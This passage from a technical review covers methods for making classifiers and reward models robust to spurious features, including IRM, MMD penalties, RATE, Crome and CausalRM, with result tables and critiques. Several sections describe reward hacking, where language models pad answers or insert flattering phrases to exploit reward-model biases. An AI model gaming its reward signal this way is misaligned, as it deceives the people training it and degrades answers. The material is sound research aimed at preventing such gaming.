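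The same paper's statistical results are more useful in practice. They concern a linear model where environments differ in how strongly the label drives the spurious features. If the environments are identical, no amount of data can determine the invariant features. If the differences cover all the spurious directions, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², where γ measures how much the environments differ, so halving γ quadruples the data required. The paper's general condition for covering every direction requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, which matches the threshold found by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

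### Comparisons with ordinary training

Wang and Veitch wrote in 2022 that benchmarks show each family of invariance methods helping in some situations but none consistently beating ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with current models and data augmentation, matched the best methods for generalising to new environments.

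Zhou and colleagues ran a more recent but much smaller comparison. Besides Colored MNIST, they used CelebA and Waterbirds. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and the nuisance is sex. The task in Waterbirds is to recognise the type of bird, and the nuisance is the background. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over five runs.

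| Data set and setting | Ordinary training | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, identical environments | 54% | 61% | not reported |
| Colored MNIST, very different environments | 76% | 84% | not reported |
| CelebA, strong shared bias | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA, no shared bias | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds, strong shared bias | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds, no shared bias | 84% | 86% | 87% |

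IRM did better than ordinary training in every row, but the reason is unclear. In the first row, the environments are identical, so according to the paper's theory they contain no information about which feature is stable. The gain of seven percentage points must have another source, perhaps a general regularising effect of the penalty. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the two settings differ in the strength of the bias itself, so IRM's improvement from one to the other is little evidence of how much diverse environments help. Ordinary training improved even more between the two settings.

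In a separate test on Colored MNIST, quadrupling the training data improved accuracy in the new environment far more than switching from ordinary training to IRM. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72%, ordinary training 69%, and a model that saw only grey images 82%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91%, 90% and 93%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a quick check before using any of these methods. It measures how much the correlation with the label varies across environments for each feature, or for each component of a trained model's representation. They recommend collecting data from more varied environments, instead of more data from similar ones, if the correlations barely differ.

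## Specifying the causes instead of the nuisances in reward models

When nobody can name the nuisances, a developer can instead specify what should matter, as in the earlier proposal to use only the causes of the label. Researchers have recently tried this with reward models, which score a language model's answers by how good people would find them. Developers train a reward model on human choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the language model.

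### Reward models and their nuisances

Let r(Q, A) be the score of answer A to question Q. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers A_1 to A_2 with probability

σ(r(Q, A_1) − r(Q, A_2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer can then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A simpler method is best-of-N selection, where the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

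If annotators tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may reward length. A language model trained on its scores can then get higher scores by padding its answers, which is an example of reward hacking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links reward hacking to models that are accurate on their training distribution but have not learned what causes the label. It adds that combining several reward models can help but does not solve the problem.

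Reward models can be swayed by many nuisances stranger than the well-known ones of length, formatting and flattery. The benchmark reWordBench applies edits that mostly preserve meaning, such as adding spaces around punctuation, appending a random Twitter handle, or writing "# bad" after each line of the better computer program. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, report that an ordinary reward model picked the better answer 81% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, but only 60% after such edits (guessing would give 50%).

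Even rare nuisances matter when a developer selects for high scores. Suppose a reward model gives a large undeserved bonus to a phrase that appears in 1% of answers. Only about 2% of pairs of answers contain the phrase, so the bonus hardly affects test accuracy. But in a set of 32 answers to the same question, at least one contains the phrase more than a quarter of the time, and best-of-N selection would then choose an answer with the phrase.

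### Penalising named nuisances

The baseline is to name a nuisance Z and penalise the reward model for depending on it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this with the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between distributions used earlier for text classifiers. For a nuisance with many values, such as length, they sort the answers into M bins and add up the distances between the rewards in every pair of bins:

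preference loss + λ Σ_{m,m'} MMD(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)).

The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of bins. For demographic terms they used 60 bins, which make 1,770 pairs. They also tested a conditional version that applies the penalty separately to the chosen and rejected answers.

To test for flattery, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained Llama-3 8B, a small language model, on the resulting rewards. The share of test questions for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. This measure is lenient because a question does not count even if 49 of its 50 answers contain the phrase.

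This result fits the earlier theory. The researchers added the phrase based on which answer had been chosen, so the label shaped the text. That makes the data anti-causal, and the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. Ordinary annotators read an answer before judging it, so the unconditional penalty is appropriate for their choices if there is no selection.

On other data, neither version was consistently better. In one experiment, which involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, the researchers filtered the training data so that every positive review was about one concept, such as food or music. The table gives accuracy on test reviews that mention the concept, averaged over three concepts for each data set.

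| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| IMDB | 73.9% | 57.6% | 88.0% |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0% | 82.4% | 65.3% |

The conditional penalty reduced the measured bias on all three data sets, but on IMDB it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off to future work.

For length, language models trained with either penalty did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a direct length penalty. On a test of demographic discrimination, where lower is better, the average score fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

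Length also illustrates a limit of the approach. Complete answers tend to be longer than incomplete ones, so a reward that is independent of length cannot give full credit for completeness.

### Measuring an attribute's effect by rewriting twice

Before penalising a nuisance, a developer may want to know whether the reward model responds to it at all. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers is unreliable, because the long ones may also be better. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead estimate the average change in reward if an attribute W changed from 0 to 1 and everything else about the answer stayed the same:

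E[r(Q, A(1)) − r(Q, A(0))].

One method uses a language model to rewrite each answer with the opposite value of W. Rewriting also changes other things, so the model then rewrites the new version back to the original value of W, and the method compares the two rewrites, leaving out the original answer.

One example is a film review that begins with a vowel and has many typing errors. Its reward was −7.6. The language model rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no errors and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

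Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must have the same distribution whichever way the attribute is changed, and their effect on the reward must simply add to that of everything else. Correcting typing errors probably satisfies the first assumption, but changing length may not. If the language model adds a fact whenever it lengthens an answer and removes one whenever it shortens one, the two rewrites will differ by a fact as well as in length, and the estimated effect of length will include the value of that fact.

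In the vowel test, the researchers put typing errors only into reviews beginning with a vowel. As they added more errors, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimates from the original reviews and from a single rewrite became increasingly wrong. When they applied the method to several leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison did. They suggest that reported length bias may be largely an artefact of how people measure it. One model designed to correct length bias had improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and may have started penalising complexity.

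An average effect near zero does not establish invariance, because individual effects can cancel out. Reber and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity carries over to a language model trained on it. Like the penalties, the method requires someone to name the attribute first.

### How Crome uses a list of causes

Srivastava and colleagues call their own method Crome. It requires no list of nuisances. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and on the answer's causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance:

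R*(Q, A) = f*(Q, C(A)).

They also assume that this relation would stay the same if other people labelled the answers or another model wrote them, whereas the correlations between the reward and the answer's other features might change. This is the earlier argument for predicting from causes, except that flattery can also be a cause of the recorded label, because it may cause annotators to choose an answer. Excluding it requires a judgement about what people ought to reward, and in Crome a language model makes that judgement.

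The method has five steps.

1. **List the attributes.** For each question, a language model reads two example answers and names five attributes that matter, with weights that add up to 1. It then describes what would strengthen or weaken each attribute.
2. **Edit one attribute at a time.** The language model makes the preferred answer worse in one attribute, or the rejected answer better in one attribute, and tries to leave everything else alone. Each edited answer forms a pair with its original, and the label says which of the two is better. A further prompt checks the edit.
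3. **Create ties.** Two answers to the same question, either original or edited, are attached to an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie.
4. **Filter.** An ordinary reward model predicts the outcome of each new pair. Crome keeps the pair only if the predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the target, which is 0.5 for a tie.
5. **Train.** The reward model learns from the original pairs and the new ones together.

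Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 preference pairs from the UltraFeedback data set and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model. The final training set was about 3.5 times as large as the original.

Let Δ be the difference between the scores of two answers, with the better one first. The loss for an ordinary pair is −log σ(Δ). For a tie it is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would encourage large differences, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.

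When a language model rewrites an answer, it leaves traces, such as corrected typing errors. Making some answers better and others worse also keeps these traces from reliably predicting the label, because the rewritten answer is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. This requires the filter to keep similar numbers of both kinds of pair.

### Crome's results

The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. RRM is an earlier method that also adds answers from other questions. A pairwise model reads both answers together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

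| Reward model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome | Crome minus RRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 | 5.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley–Terry | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.18 | 82.04 | 83.15 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley–Terry | 72.73 | 78.20 | 80.81 | 2.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 53.75 | 66.23 | 70.69 | 4.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Bradley–Terry | 65.52 | 66.95 | 72.45 | 5.50 |

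The largest gain in the paper's table is 5.50 percentage points, although the abstract reports an improvement of up to 5.4% and the introduction one of up to 4.5%. The average gain over RRM is 3.5 points, mostly from reasoning and from safety questions, where Crome gained between 6 and 12 points. On ordinary chat questions, Crome did slightly worse than RRM in five of the six comparisons. The Gemma-2-9B results are averages of three training runs that varied little, but the others come from single runs.

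Some of the improvement may come from the language model's knowledge rather than the causal design. When the researchers replaced Gemini with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, the gain over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining gain as a sign that the method matters more than the model's knowledge. But about half the gain disappeared, so the model's quality matters too.

The reWordBench test is more relevant to unnamed nuisances, because Crome's training never deliberately included the benchmark's edits. The benchmark was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. The pairwise Gemma-2-9B model reached 72.71% accuracy with Crome, 64.68% with RRM and 59.97% with ordinary training. Crome was better on 21 of 23 kinds of edit, but much of its lead existed before the edits. By the benchmark's measure of relative loss, Crome lost 19.78% of its accuracy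 and RRM lost 21.54%, so the edits still reduced accuracy substantially.

Best-of-N selection tests how reward models perform when developers use their scores to choose answers. Gemma-2-9B answered 2,985 questions, each reward model chose one answer per question, and GPT-4 compared the choices. With 4 answers to choose from, Crome's choice won 28.03% of the comparisons and RRM's won 14.13%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45.46% and 22.01%. In both cases, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that were not ties. GPT-4 was instructed to give little weight to style, format and length, which is much the same standard that Crome was designed to meet.

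On a test with harmful requests, 39.39% of attacks succeeded when Crome chose among 32 answers, compared with 41.70% for RRM and 42.11% for the ordinary reward model. When Crome chose between only 2 answers, 32.18% succeeded. Choosing among more answers made the results less safe with every reward model tested, so Crome reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### Causes that are missing from the list

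A list of causes can be incomplete, and training cannot directly distinguish a missing cause from a nuisance, because neither is on the list and both may be correlated with people's choices.

Suppose the true reward is C + D, where C is accuracy, which is on the list of causes, and D is openness about uncertainty, which is not. Edits that change only C provide no information about D. Whether the learned reward still includes D depends on the original preferences and the ties.

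Srivastava and colleagues also tested a kind of tie that makes the danger easy to see. The language model rewrites the worse answer until its listed attributes match those of the better one, keeps its other features, and the label calls the two equal. If the answers still differ in D, that label is wrong. Suppose that a share t of all the pairs that differ in D are ties of this kind, while the others teach the correct weight of 1. With squared error, the model chooses the weight b that minimises

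(1 − t)(b − 1)² + tb²,

so b = 1 − t. If half of these pairs are ties, D loses half its weight. A nuisance with the same pattern in the data would also lose half its weight, since the calculation does not depend on whether D is a real cause.

Pairing both answers with an unrelated question is safer in this respect, because the reward model can learn that openness about uncertainty matters only when the answer is relevant.

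The choice of attributes can also be disputed. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the language model lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. Format is one of the paper's standard examples of a nuisance, but it is reasonable to count it here because the user asked for a table. Including conciseness means that length should affect the reward again. These choices may be good for this question, but a person or a model still has to decide what counts as a nuisance.

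### Edits that change two things at once

In the same worked example, the edit meant to make the answer less clear changes too much. The language model removed the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat and an example about cleared forests, which made the answer less clear but also shorter and less complete. The edit still passed the prompted check for whether all other attributes were unchanged. The edit meant to reduce accuracy replaced correct explanations with false ones and left the length nearly the same.

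Suppose the reward model's score is aC + vS, where C is clarity and S is length, and each edit meant to reduce clarity lowers both C and S by 1. The original then scores a + v higher than the edited version. A model that rewards only clarity (a = 1, v = 0) therefore fits these pairs exactly as well as one that rewards only length (a = 0, v = 1).

Srivastava and colleagues recognise that edits can carry other features along, and they intend the ties to repair this. The clear answer and its shorter, less clear version are attached to an unrelated question, where the label says that neither deserves a higher score. This rules out a reward model that gives points for length regardless of the question. It does not rule out one that gives points for length only when the answer is relevant. Let m be 1 if an answer addresses the question and 0 if it does not, and consider

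r = m(aC + vS).

Every answer to an unrelated question gets a score of 0, so the ties hold for any a and v, and the edited pairs still fix only the sum a + v. Srivastava and colleagues' explanation has the same gap. They write that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant, which still lets bullet points earn a reward in a relevant answer.

Other edits help to separate clarity from length. Making an answer less concise adds length and lowers the target score, which discourages the model from rewarding length. An edit that changes clarity but not length would separate them directly, but someone would have to know to hold length fixed, and the method was meant to work without that knowledge.

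In experiments, all the versions with ties did better than edited pairs alone. Ties based on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and rewritten ties with matching attributes gave the best results on reWordBench. Real reward models may therefore tend to learn simpler rules than the formula with m, although the labels do not require this.

### What Crome's proof assumes

Srivastava and colleagues support the method with a theorem about an idealised version, in which each attribute is either +1 or −1. The true reward is a sum of terms that each involve one or two causal attributes, and only a few terms have non-zero coefficients. Each edit reverses one causal attribute and leaves the other causal attributes unchanged. No causal attribute affects any nuisance.

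Under these assumptions, an edit never changes a nuisance, so any term that involves only nuisances cancels when one subtracts the original's score from the edited version's. The theorem analyses a regression that fits these differences exactly with the smallest possible total of absolute coefficients. With k causal attributes, ℓ nuisances and m edited pairs, the proof bounds the error in the estimated coefficients by

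4√2 · ‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)),

where ‖θ_rest‖₁ is the total size of the true coefficients apart from a few of the largest. The attraction of this bound is that the number of nuisances appears only inside a logarithm. With five causal attributes, going from 10 nuisances to 10,000 less than doubles the second term in the brackets.

But the first term is large when there are few causal attributes. With five, as in the experiments, it makes the bound at least 4.5 times the total size of the coefficients in θ_rest. The proof leaves fewer than k/80 of the largest coefficients out of θ_rest, which means none when k = 5, so θ_rest contains every coefficient. Setting them all to zero would give an error no larger than their total size, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this scale.

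The last assumption also excludes the clarity edit, where removing an explanation made the answer shorter. The ties are meant to handle such cases, but the theorem covers only edited pairs, so it leaves out both the ties and the original preferences. A reward model can still learn to use nuisances from those preferences. Srivastava and colleagues say their guarantees indicate how the method might work but do not predict its performance.

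### Learning both kinds of factor

A more ambitious approach is to list neither the causes nor the nuisances. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, train a reward model called CausalRM to divide its internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part of 512. Only the causal part determines the reward. Training combines four aims:

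- The causal part should predict people's choices.
- Both parts should stay close to a standard normal distribution, which limits how much information they carry.
- The two parts together should be enough to reconstruct the original representation.
- The non-causal part should not predict people's choices. A second predictor tries to extract them from it, and training changes the representation in whatever direction makes that predictor worse.

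The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher. InfoRM limits the information in its representation but does not divide it. GoalRM learns its representation by contrasting preferred and rejected answers.

| Test | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same sources as training | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics, other sources | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
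| Dialogue, same source as training | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue, other sources | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, same source | 59.2 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 70.6 |
| Dialogue with planted phrase, other sources | 53.9 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 61.2 |

For the last two rows, the researchers placed "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. In the test, they added it to 30% of each kind. On dialogue from the same source, the standard model scored 11.4 points lower than when trained on clean data, while CausalRM scored 1.7 points lower. They describe this as a test of sycophancy, although the phrase contains no flattery. In mathematics, CausalRM's average reward barely changed with the length of the solution. Language models trained on its scores solved 74.0% of problems from familiar sources and 89.6%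 from others, compared with 72.5% and 88.5% for the next best method.

It is less clear what makes the "causal" part causal. A nuisance is a problem because it predicts people's choices in the training data. The fourth aim therefore pushes it out of the non-causal part, and the first aim rewards the model for putting it in the causal part. The other two aims do not distinguish causes from nuisances. Suppose that people prefer the accurate answer in 80% of pairs and the answer with the planted phrase in 80%, independently. If accuracy and the phrase are equally easy to represent, exchanging their roles leaves every part of the training objective unchanged. The objective separates information that predicts preferences from information that does not. Identifying the causes requires a further assumption, as in other attempts to recover hidden factors from a single data set.

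Yang and colleagues' derivation of the objective concerns how much information the causal part retains, and it does not close this gap. CausalRM did resist the planted phrase, and that still needs an explanation. Limiting the information may have favoured content over the phrase, or the combination of aims may have changed what the model learned first. The comparison with InfoRM does not isolate the effect of dividing the representation, because the weight on the term that limits information also differed, at 0.1 for InfoRM and 0.001 for CausalRM.

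### Comparing the methods

The published figures do not show whether Crome or CausalRM works better. Yang and colleagues' main comparisons do not include Crome, and the two groups used different training data and mostly different tests. Each group also evaluated its own method.

A third method specifies a single cause: how well an answer fits the intention behind the question. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (April 2026) measures this by trying to predict the question from the answer, and uses the resulting score in training the reward model. It reports an improvement of 3.6% on RewardBench over an ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters. This improvement cannot be compared directly with Crome's gains over RRM, because the baseline here is ordinary training. The score may also create a new nuisance, since an answer that repeats the question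 at length would make the question easy to predict.
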